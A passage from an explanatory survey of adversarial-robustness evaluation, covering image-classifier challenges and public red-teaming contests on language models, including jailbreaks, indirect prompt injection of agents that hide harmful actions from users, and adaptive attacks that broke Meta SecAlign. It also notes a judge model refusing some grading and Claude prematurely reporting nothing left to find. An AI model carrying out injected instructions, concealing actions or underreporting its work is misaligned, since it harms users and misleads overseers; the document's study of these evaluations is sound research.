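These figures matter for the MNIST challenge because it also used ε = 0.3. A model that agreed with people on every image would change its answer whenever a perturbation changed the digit, and that would count as an error in the challenge. If 26% is typical of the test set, such a model could score at most about 74%, while Mądry's network still scores 88.00% under the best attack on it. The 26% estimate comes from about 100 images and could be off by several points, but probably not by the 14 points between the two scores.

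The MNIST network with 92.98% certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 provably keeps the same answer when a certified image is altered within that limit. If people see a different digit in altered versions of 26% of the test images, then at least 19% of the test set is both certified and open to such a change, and the network is guaranteed to misclassify those altered versions. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a network with 87% certified accuracy at ε = 0.4. It agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automated examples and on 12% of the handmade ones, and the latter is about the rate expected from guessing.

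Choosing a smaller ε reduces the problem without removing it. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models robust only to changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended ones. There is also no easy replacement for ℓ∞. An ideal distance measure would always put an image closer to others of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a measure, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so building the measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

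The same experiments weaken Sharma and Chen's case a little. In one example, Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. In the earlier study, automated attacks that altered about 26 pixels on average changed the label people gave in 55% of cases. EAD's most successful version made a total change equal to flipping 58 pixels from black to white. It was not designed to imitate another digit, but some of its images may still have been hard for people to read.

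### The highest score worth reaching

On CIFAR-10 the bound is much tighter, but the best models are now robust enough that the same question arises. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network that leads RobustBench and then examined the images that fooled it.

They had also trained many smaller networks to learn how the loss under attack depends on the number of weights N and the number of training images D. For synthetic images as good as real ones, they fitted

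L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, but E remains. This floor limits accuracy to about 90%, regardless of how much compute is used. Getting close to that limit would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for their best model.

To find the source of the limit, three members of the team and the 2023 language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong, marking each answer as high or low confidence. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer matched their original labels. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model. Fort's lecture audience had made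 similar mistakes.

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. Assuming they would have been right on all 7,371 images that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted limit, which Bartoldson and colleagues take as support for both estimates. Some caution is warranted, because the limit comes from extrapolating a curve over many orders of magnitude and the human figure comes from three people who worked on the paper. The three people also made mistakes on the unaltered photographs, so the attack did not cause all their errors.

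A sensible target on this board is therefore nearer 90% than 100%. A model that reached 98% would be suspect, because it would probably be ignoring changes that people can see. The limit may be below 90%, because the other 7,371 photographs may have allowed changes that alter what people see but not the model's answer. Nobody looked for these, since AutoAttack searches for changes that fool the model.

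Invalid images explain only part of the current shortfall, since people could still recognise 1,902 of the 2,629 images that fooled the model. Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving the other 727 out of the benchmark, which raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction is generous, because an attack that had to keep the object recognisable might have fooled the model on many of the same photographs with a different change. The model's score on the full test set under such an attack could lie between 73.71% and 80.98%, if AutoAttack's results on the other images hold.

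### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust accuracy treats every input as if someone had attacked it. Most users also care about unaltered inputs, on which robust models usually do worse. *VanillaBench* compares 186 models from four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary models. These are the average gaps in accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points:

| Leaderboard | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind the same or a similar architecture |
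|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The right-hand column is the better measure of how much adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy, because the best ordinary model often has a stronger design. Its figures are approximate, because for about half of the models nobody had published the same network's accuracy after ordinary training, so the benchmark substitutes a related network. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ gap grows slightly to 7.9.

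Averages over all entries also include many old models. On unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, the ten most robust models under the ℓ∞ bound are 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.50%. The top entry on RobustBench reaches 93.68%, or 632 errors on the 10,000 images instead of 50. But the undefended WideResNet that RobustBench lists for comparison reaches 94.78%, only 1.1 points more than the top entry. The fairest comparison would be with the top entry's own network trained on the same 300 million synthetic images without attacks, but VanillaBench found no published result for an ordinary version of that network.

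Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a share p of all inputs are attacked as strongly as in the benchmark, a model's overall accuracy is

(1 − p) · ordinary accuracy + p · robust accuracy

If the best ordinary model fails on every attacked image, as the undefended WideResNet does, the top robust model has higher overall accuracy only when more than about 7% of images are attacked. Against the undefended WideResNet, the threshold is only 1.5%. This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful, which favours the ordinary model, since an attacker will pick the errors that do the most harm.

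Some entries combine a robust network with an ordinary one to reduce the trade-off. One such model from 2024 has 95.23% accuracy on unaltered images, more than the undefended WideResNet, and 68.06% under AutoAttack. Compared with the top entry, it is about 1.6 points more accurate on unaltered images and 5.7 points less accurate under attack. RobustBench ranks it eighth because the ranking uses only accuracy under attack.

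### Is the bound worth keeping?

Sharma and Chen called the 0.3 limit "unrealistic", and few researchers defend ℓ∞ as a description of real attackers. Carlini and colleagues note that in malware detection, the attacker has to keep the program working but has no reason to keep the changes small. Brown and colleagues calculated that fewer than one in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴ possible images lie within 16 brightness steps of an ImageNet test photograph. This is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because nearly all the other images are meaningless static, but they also include every new photograph an attacker might take.

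The appropriate attacks and bounds depend on why someone is testing the model. Carlini and colleagues list three purposes: stopping an actual attacker, finding rare failures, and measuring how far machines are from human perception. A spam filter needs a threat model based on what spammers do. For finding rare failures, even an unrealistic attacker can be useful. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, while an attack searches for it deliberately. Comparing machines with human perception requires a bound within which people's own answers stay the same. On MNIST, a bound of 0.3 fails that condition for perhaps a quarter of the digits.

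Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small ℓp changes (such as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) as necessary but not sufficient. This holds only if the changes are small enough. The description is mostly right at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, because people could still identify most of the images that fooled the best model. It is wrong at 0.4 on MNIST, because a model has to misread some digits to get a high score.

The main argument for ℓ∞ is still that anyone can check whether an image stays within the bound, whereas nobody knows how to write "still looks like a bird" as inequalities for a verifier. The bird-or-bicycle contest did not use an ℓ∞ bound, so it needed paid labellers, a review board and an appeals procedure. It never got past its warm-up. The 2017 challenges, which needed only a script and an email address, ran for years.

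Robustness to small changes is still hard to achieve, even with a simple bound on those changes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call it a "toy" problem on which a decade of work has made slow progress. They argue that research on language models is now in a worse position because its problems are both less clearly defined and harder to solve.

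## Public challenges for language models

When the target is a language model, attackers write text instead of altering pixels, and organisers set no limit on how far that text may differ from an ordinary message. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get harmful help that the developer wants the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but an outsider has planted instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Organisers therefore define the threat model by where the attacker may write and what the attacker wants the model to do.

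Each language-model contest also has its own questions or scenarios, at most a few dozen in the contests below, whereas everyone who attacked the CIFAR-10 challenge network altered the same 10,000 photographs. A script can check whether a classifier's answer matches a label, but a person or another model has to judge whether a language model's response gives dangerous help. Most contestants reach the target model through a web interface and never see its weights.

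### Four contests

In February 2025, the AI company Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its model Claude that had two filters, one for the user's messages and one for the model's answers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

The security company Gray Swan opened a contest with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) the following month. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules. The agents had simulated tools, and one, for example, acted as a clerk with access to patient records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers 44 scenarios and 22 models. Gray Swan (2025) hid the models' names from participants.

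In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-20b and gave contestants three weeks to report vulnerabilities in the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it runs on most laptops with 16GB of memory. The vulnerabilities had to be "novel" (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*). MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) gives the number of participants and entries. A panel from OpenAI and other laboratories picked ten winning teams, which each received $50,000, according to Turkmenportal.

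In late 2025, Gray Swan held another agent contest, this time only for prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 models.

| Contest | Access | Participants and attempts | Prizes | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Feb 2025 | interface | 339 people, over 300,000 chats | $55,000 | detailed answers to all eight questions, with a larger prize for using one method throughout | four participants passed all eight, one of them with one method |
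| Gray Swan and AISI, Mar–Apr 2025 | interface | almost 2,000 people, 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 | a specified breach of the agent's rules | over 62,000 successes; all 22 models failed in every scenario |
| OpenAI, Aug 2025 | weights | over 5,900 people, more than 600 entries | $500,000 | a new vulnerability, as judged by a panel | ten winning teams, no common score |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | interface | 464 people, 271,588 attempts | $40,000 | a specified harmful action, usually hidden from the user | 8,648 successes; all 13 models failed at least once |

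Only Anthropic's contest set out to test separate filters. Anthropic had trained them on artificial examples of allowed and forbidden exchanges, some in the style of known jailbreaks, and left them unchanged during the week-long contest. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch their filters off so that their contest would test only the models. gpt-oss-20b also has no separate filter when run from the downloaded weights. OpenAI had removed harmful material, especially on dangerous biology, from the model's training text, but this is not adversarial training.

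SecAlign-70B, a Meta model in the second Gray Swan contest, had the best-documented training against attacks of the targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* compares models by developer, size and capability, but not by whether their developers had trained them on attacks.

### What counts as a success

Anthropic had claimed only that its filters were robust to universal jailbreaks, which are methods that each work on every question. In an earlier test of a prototype, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding one. The software developer Simon Willison objected to the requirement that a jailbreak be universal, because a method that works on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap.

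The image boards follow Willison's rule, since an attacker may use a different change for each image. Four participants got all eight answers from Anthropic's system, so by that rule the public broke it completely. Under Anthropic's stricter rule, it failed only once, after five days. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) tested the system's successor with recruited attackers and help from government institutes.

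Anthropic had Claude judge each answer by comparing it with the answer of a model that had no safeguards. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one of the questions. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the judge would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. That is a low error rate, but the headline result depended on a handful of people, so Anthropic regraded the submissions of two users who had passed the seventh question and failed the eighth. The technical paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a different rule, which requires an answer to cover a minimum number of expected topics. Changing that minimum would change the score even if the model stayed the same.

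Agents are easier to judge, because a program can check whether the agent took the forbidden action. In the second Gray Swan contest, most scenarios also used a judge model, which rated the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10. Its main task was to check that the reply did not give the attack away. An attack had to pass both tests, so

success rate = share of attempts with the harmful action × share of those that also satisfied the judge model

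Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the judge model passed about 53% of those as concealed, which gives an attack success rate of 8.5%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust, the success rate was 0.5% and the judge passed 23.7% of harmful actions, so the model took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Without the concealment requirement, Gemini's rate would roughly double and Claude's would quadruple, shrinking the gap between them from a factor of 17 to about 8.

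The success rate depends just as much on the choice of denominator. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging. In the earlier contest with AISI, 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the published average is 12.7% because it counts user sessions. The models, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed between the contests, so the similar rates of 3.4% and 3.2% are not evidence of a lack of progress.

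A rate per attempt also depends on who takes part. In the second contest, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. An unskilled attacker who fails a thousand times makes the model look more robust, whereas the same attacker would not affect the leading score on an image leaderboard.

The closest equivalent to an attack score is the share of scenarios in which no attack succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 0%, having failed in all 37 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 would score 65%, having failed in 13. If the roughly 12,000 attempts on Claude had been spread evenly across scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance of success, Claude would have resisted every attack in only about seven scenarios, but it did so in 24. Its weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios, which the average success rate doesn't show.

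### Meta SecAlign and its outside tests

In July 2025, researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley released the weights and training code for two SecAlign models, which are versions of Meta's Llama models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. They have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Meta SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI and Google also trained some models to resist prompt injection, but that outsiders could neither reproduce that training nor try gradient-based attacks on the models.

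Chen and colleagues gave the model a separate slot for untrusted text so that it could tell this text from the user's instructions. They then built about 19,000 training examples.

1. Take an instruction and the text it refers to from a public collection.
2. Insert an unrelated instruction from the same collection at the start or end of the text, chosen at random.
3. Have the original Llama model carry out the user's instruction without the insertion. This gives the preferred answer, y₊.
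4. Have it carry out the inserted instruction. This gives the rejected answer, y₋.

For example, the user may ask for a summary of a product review that ends with a request for a poem. The summary is then the preferred answer and the poem the rejected one. Training uses direct preference optimisation, whose loss for each example is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y₊) / π₀(y₊) ) − log( π(y₋) / π₀(y₋) ) ] )

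Here π is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original model, σ is the sigmoid function and β is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the summary and halves that of the poem, the loss falls to 0.626.

SecAlign learns from attacked inputs, but the insertions stay the same throughout training. It therefore lacks the fresh attacks that define adversarial training.

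Chen and colleagues claimed "state-of-the-art robustness" for the larger model. These are some of the success rates they measured for injected instructions:

| Benchmark | Undefended Llama | SecAlign-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 93.8% | 1.4% | 0% |
| SEP | 88.4% | 4.8% | 14.8% |
| InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0.5% | 22.7% |
| AgentDojo | 14.1% | 2.1% | 20.4% |

The last two benchmarks test agents with tools, which had not appeared in training, so the defence carried over to a new kind of task. It also reduced ordinary performance only slightly. But Chen and colleagues acknowledged that none of the attacks in these tests had been optimised against the model, and suspected that optimised attacks would do much better.

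One of their own experiments gave similar evidence. A model trained on examples built from a different collection, with longer texts, followed 66.8% of SEP's injected instructions, while the versions trained on the usual collection followed at most 4.8%. They suspected that an instruction buried in a long text was too easy to ignore and so taught the model little, much as weak attacks teach image models little during training.

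Nasr and colleagues published the first major outside result three months after the release. Their automated search, which adapted its injections to the defence, succeeded 96% of the time on AgentDojo, compared with the 2% that Chen and colleagues had reported. On the scale used by the image leaderboards, the attack score fell from about 98% to 4%. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the defence provides "essentially no protection" against adaptive attackers. They blamed the reliance on fixed attacks and contrasted it with the training method of Mądry and colleagues.

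The result refutes a claim of robustness under adaptive attack, but it doesn't show whether SecAlign made the model harder to attack. The 2% came from one standard style of injection, while the search could try many versions. Measuring the benefit fairly would require running the same search with the same budget on the undefended Llama model.

The Gray Swan contest then had people attack SecAlign-70B. The model cannot process images, so at most 33 of the 41 scenarios applied to it. Gray Swan later collected up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario, and 217 of these were against SecAlign-70B. Participants must therefore have broken it in at least 25 scenarios. Most attempts still failed, since attacks succeeded no more than 8.5% of the time against any model.

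In a November 2026 test, *DefenseComposer* ran the smaller SecAlign model as an agent and measured an attack success rate of 0%. The undefended Llama model also scored 0%, because it completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks and often could not use its tools. SecAlign did no better on those tasks, and *DefenseComposer* left it out of the main comparison. Robust accuracy for image classifiers counts errors on unaltered pictures as failures, but a test that counts only successful attacks gives a perfect score to an agent that cannot do anything.

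Chen and colleagues had conceded the main weakness before anyone demonstrated it. Their paper's original title described the model as "a secure foundation LLM", but the later title, *Training LLMs against Prompt Injection for Robust Agents*, drops the phrase. Zharmagambetov also co-wrote the Gray Swan contest report, which calls for defences "beyond model-level robustness training alone", such as limits on what an agent can do with untrusted text.

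### Rechecking a result

A successful attack in one of these contests, like one on an image-model leaderboard, shows that the model can fail under the stated rules. The contests are much less useful for ranking models or tracking progress.

Testing attacks on a language model is difficult partly because the model may answer the same message differently each time. RobustBench excludes image models whose answers to the same input vary. Dziemian and colleagues tested each attack only once during the contest, and when they reran a selection of the successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Reruns worked comparatively well on the Claude and GPT models, but even there they reported only that at least half succeeded again.

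Lacking access to the weights hinders attackers less on language models than it did on CIFAR-10. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and recommend searching for text directly. People are still better at this than programs. On a selection of defences and scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in their contest collectively succeeded every time. Language models therefore have no equivalent of AutoAttack that could replace a public contest.

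More importantly, outsiders cannot keep a copy of a model they can attack only through an interface. In 2017, contestants could check the released network against a digest published in advance. People who attack a model through an interface have to trust the organiser to keep it unchanged, and they cannot repeat the attack once the developer updates or withdraws it. By contrast, SecAlign's weights were still available for testing 16 months after their release. Work on open weights can also reveal weaknesses in closed models. Durner, who presented findings from OpenAI's contest, reports that one project's result also held for o4-mini, whose weights OpenAI had not released.

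Without fixed inputs, results from different contests can't be compared on a common scale. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's injection contest up to August 2026, and a newer three-week contest that targets agents as companies deploy them. Gray Swan planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round. This keeps the contest current, but a lower attack success rate in a later round could be due to better models, harder scenarios or weaker attackers.

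Rerunning old attacks on new models allows the models to be compared on a common scale. Of the 2,679 attacks in Gray Swan's collection, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favours the newer model, because 344 of the attacks had originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than against any other model. Attacks also transfer better from some models than from others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude. In the image contests, too, attacks built on robust substitute models transferred better.

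Outsiders can't recompute most of these scores. Gray Swan published the contest software but kept nearly all the attacks private to prevent misuse. It released only 95, which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Anyone who wants a score on the full collection has to ask Gray Swan to run the test. But participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on the open-weight ones. A developer who trains on them could get a better score on the same collection without being any safer against new attacks, and SecAlign's results on AgentDojo show how large the gap between a model's score and its safety against new attacks can be.

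## What an unbroken challenge is evidence for

Outsiders lowered the scores of the two 2017 challenge networks by only a few points, while most other defences of the period failed under adaptive attacks. People who call such a network "unbroken" usually mean that its true robust accuracy is probably not far below the lowest accuracy any attack has produced. They infer this from failed attacks, so their conclusion is weak if those attacks were weak.

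### Five premises

Concluding that a model is robust because nobody has broken it assumes that skilled people attacked it, that they worked hard and tried different attacks, that they would have reported a success, and that the contest's rules matched the robustness claim.

The first premise holds up fairly well for the white-box MNIST challenge. Its twelve outside entries came from nine people, some of whom, such as Croce, had also exposed weak defences elsewhere. Low turnout is a bigger problem. The hidden-weight phase drew about fifteen MNIST submissions, and its CIFAR-10 board lists only the organisers' own attacks. Failed attacks are the evidence for robustness, but the boards leave out most of them and don't show how many there were. This is because Mądry and colleagues promised a place only to attacks that beat all earlier ones, with possible exceptions for novel methods.

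It is harder to judge how much effort attackers made. The MNIST rules mention no cash prize, so the main reward was academic credit. That was a real incentive once the network had become a standard target, because a paper on a new attack was stronger if the attack topped the leaderboard. But it rewarded general methods that gained a few hundredths of a point on a famous model, so nobody had much reason to spend months on the peculiarities of one digit classifier.

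Many of the attempts were similar. Most of the white-box entries follow the gradient in small steps, as PGD does, and vary the loss or the starting point. Square Attack is the clear exception. Carlini and colleagues warn against counting near-duplicates as separate attacks. BIM, for example, is PGD without the random start, so a tester who has run one learns more from a different kind of attack than from the other. When Croce and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the best three attacks were 0.03 and 0.04 points apart. The results would be this close if the attacks had nearly reached the true robust accuracy, but also if they all missed the same adversarial examples. Verifiers have shown that PGD misses many adversarial examples on small MNIST networks with a large ε.

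The fourth premise is plausible for the 2017 challenges. No product depended on either network, so attackers had little to gain from keeping a successful attack secret, except perhaps for a few months while writing a paper. The premise is less plausible for language models, because a working jailbreak is useful to the person who has it.

On the fifth point, the white-box boards used the same bound and access as the original paper, so their rules matched its claim. The hidden-weight phase tested only transfer attacks, so its results were not evidence for a claim about attackers with full access. None of the rules covered the broader suggestion that secure neural networks were "within reach".

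### Updating on failed attacks

A failed attack is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the attack would have succeeded if the claim were false. Bayes' theorem turns this into a number. Let p be the probability, before any attacks, that the claim is true, and let q be the chance that one independent attempt breaks a false claim. A true claim survives every attempt, while a false one survives n attempts with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. After n failures, the probability that the claim is true is

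posterior = p / ( p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ )

With p = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Chance q of breaking a false claim | 1 failed attempt | 5 failed attempts | 20 failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.997 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Five strong attempts make the claim more likely true than false, but five weak ones barely change its probability. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured p or q for a real challenge. A prior of 0.2 is consistent with the record, since two of the nine ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked did not rely on broken gradients. Evidence since then supports a higher prior for ordinary adversarial training, while a lower one might be appropriate for a defence with an untested new component.

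The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If five people use methods so similar that they all succeed or all fail, their attempts count as one, and for q = 0.3 the posterior is 0.26 instead of 0.60. Real attempts fall between these two cases.

There is a further problem if some false claims are out of reach of every method known at the time. Call their share among false claims s. However many people try, the posterior then cannot rise above

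p / ( p + (1 − p) · s )

With p = 0.2 and s = 0.1, this limit is about 0.71. Only a new kind of attack can settle the remaining doubt.

It is possible to learn something about q by planting adversarial examples, the test that Zhang and colleagues later used on the *Ensemble everything everywhere* defence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* describes how it works for an ordinary classifier:

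1. Keep the whole network except its last layer.
2. Draw random points around a test image, some well inside the bound and some on its edge.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in the other. Every edge point is now an adversarial example for the new model.
4. Run the attack and record how often it finds an adversarial example.
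5. Try about as many random points as the attack used, to see how easy the planted examples are to find by luck.

The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of the eleven, and the paper reports breaking the other two. For evaluations like these, q was close to zero, so a defence's survival should have barely changed readers' confidence in it. Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because the planted examples may be easier to find than the real ones.

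The organisers of the 2017 challenges could not have tested entries this way, because the test requires the attack program and they received only finished images.

### Cracking contests in cryptography

Cryptographers debated the same inference two decades earlier, when companies offered a prize to anyone who could break their product and advertised it as secure if nobody claimed the money. Schneier (1998), in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, gave three reasons why an unclaimed prize proves nothing. The rules are usually unfair, because contestants get less information than cryptanalysts normally assume an attacker has. Nobody controls the analysis, so ten people working 100 hours each may all have tried the same thing. And the prizes are too small to attract experts.

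His best example is FEAL, an encryption algorithm from the 1980s. Its designers published an encrypted file and offered a prize for the original text. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke the algorithm repeatedly by other means. Similarly, no outsider beat the organisers' score in the hidden-weight phase on CIFAR-10, although attacks with more access did far better.

Schneier valued a competent cryptanalyst's time at $125 an hour, so a $10,000 prize buys two weeks of work. At that rate, the $55,000 from Anthropic's 2025 contest would pay for 440 hours, or about 80 minutes for each of the 339 participants. People clearly enter such contests for reasons other than the prize money. Schneier thought that experts preferred work they were paid for or could publish, and publication drew them to the MNIST board.

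A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, *Re* (1998), added a fourth objection, that the people most able to break a product may keep quiet until it is on sale, when the knowledge is worth more.

Schneier did approve of the RSA factoring challenges, because researchers already wanted to factor large numbers. His own company offered $10,000 for the best criticism, in any form, of its cipher Twofish. He considered a contest fair if the algorithm was public and fully specified and nobody had defined winning in advance. The white-box boards meet the first condition but not the second, since they accept only changes within ε and count only errors. These restrictions also make their entries comparable, whereas OpenAI's more open-ended contest produced no common score.

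Schneier thinks trust in a system should depend on how much analysis it has survived, and public cipher competitions are usually defended on these grounds. Bernstein writes in *Cryptographic competitions* that the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) contest greatly increased confidence in some ciphers. The SHA-3 hash function contest drew 64 submissions from 200 cryptographers, and many security evaluations followed.

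Public scrutiny does have a measurable effect, though a smaller one than its reputation suggests. In 2017, the US standards agency NIST published 69 proposals for cryptography that should withstand quantum computers. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, checked how they had fared by November 2023, counting a proposal as broken if its smallest version was easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key:

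| Group | Proposals | Known to be broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Selected by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 (36%) |

These counts allow a rough check of the updating formula. If every proposal without a known break is secure, p was 36/69, or 52%. The first round exposed 21 of the 33 bad proposals, so q for the whole round was 64%. Surviving the round raised the probability of being secure from 52% to 36/48, or 75%. The other quarter of the survivors failed within five years, and Bernstein warns that the true failure rates could be much higher.

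The proposals that NIST selected did worse than the survivors as a whole. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security, or that selection attracted more attacks. The failures were also related, since four selected proposals built on the same kind of mathematics were broken together. He adds that any process that drops broken systems looks perfect at the moment of selection. A leaderboard of defences has this weakness to a greater degree, because ranking models by their scores under attack favours those whose scores are still too high, as MeanSparse's were before someone wrote a better attack.

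A new attacker can also find a weakness that years of expert review missed. HAWK, a signature scheme in a later NIST contest, had survived two rounds of review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible and another made it work, so even identical attackers can get different results.

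The same project shows how a good reputation can keep a system from being tested. When Anthropic set Claude to work on AES, the first runs ended with Claude reporting that nothing easy was left to find. After the researchers repeatedly told it to look for new ideas, it sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, with 7 of the full cipher's 10 rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800. The full cipher remains unbroken.

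In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Until the announcement, outsiders would have counted these systems as unbroken, although the two companies already knew about the flaws. The companies nevertheless repeat the traditional view that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

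### Where the comparison with machine learning fails

In both cryptography and adversarial machine learning, the attacker should know the design, one successful attack outweighs many failed ones, and similar attempts or designs provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. But three differences make an unbroken challenge weaker evidence of security for a neural network than for a cipher.

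Ciphers have a much larger margin of safety than machine learning defences. *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2019) compares the attacker's chance of success in the two fields. Cryptographers aim for 2⁻¹²⁸ and call a system broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, a good defence lets the attacker win about half the time, and people call it broken when the attacker always wins. A cipher can therefore lose much of its theoretical strength before any user is in danger, and attacks on reduced versions give early warning. By contrast, Mądry's CIFAR-10 network already misclassifies 56% of the test images under attack.

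Everyone who uses the AES cipher runs the same function, so each failed attack on it is evidence of security for all of them. Years of attacks on Mądry's network are some evidence that its training method works, but a company that trains a new model with that method will have different weights, which nobody has attacked.

The third difference is that cryptographers can say exactly what they are trying to prevent. Carlini describes machine learning as "crypto pre-Shannon", meaning before Claude Shannon defined secrecy mathematically in the 1940s. For images, the ℓ∞ bound is only a stand-in for such a definition. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) notes that cryptographers settled on AES in under six years, while researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break after more than six years of work on adversarial examples. He does credit the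 field with learning how to test defences properly.

### Sampling error and test-set reuse

Even if the attacks were perfect, a leaderboard score would be exact for the test images but only an estimate for new ones. The best two entries on the white-box MNIST board reduced the model's accuracy to 88.00% and 88.04%, a difference of four images on the fixed 10,000-image test set. Rerunning the two files gives the same counts, so the comparison on those images has no sampling error.

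Someone who wants to know how the network would do on new digits from the same source has only a sample. For an accuracy a measured on n images, the standard error is

√( a(1 − a) / n ) = √( 0.88 × 0.12 / 10,000 ) ≈ 0.0032

or about 0.32 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 87.4% to 88.6%, which is wide enough to contain the ten best entries on the board.

The comparison between two attacks is more precise than this suggests, because both used the same images. If the better attack succeeds on four images where the other fails, and the other succeeds on none where the better one fails, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.02 points. If the two attacks succeed on 52 and 48 images where the other fails, the difference is still four images, but its standard error is 0.1 points, and the order could easily change on new digits. The leaderboard lists only the totals,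 so readers can't tell which case applies.

Reusing one test set for years could add a bias that these formulas leave out. If researchers keep whichever model does best on the same 10,000 images, some of the apparent progress may be luck with those images. Mądry's networks could not gain from this after 2017, because their weights were fixed. The concern applies to RobustBench, which scores each new model on test images that developers have known for years.

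Studies of ordinary accuracy suggest that reusing a test set leaves model rankings mostly intact. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) collected about 2,000 new images in the style of the originals and tested 30 models on them. Accuracy for some well-known designs fell from 93% to about 85%, but models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. If the progress had come from heavy reuse of the test set, the newest models should have lost most of their lead. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) likewise found no diminishing returns from reuse on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. People did about equally well on the old and new CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for models, so the drop probably reflects the models' sensitivity to slight changes in the kind of image.

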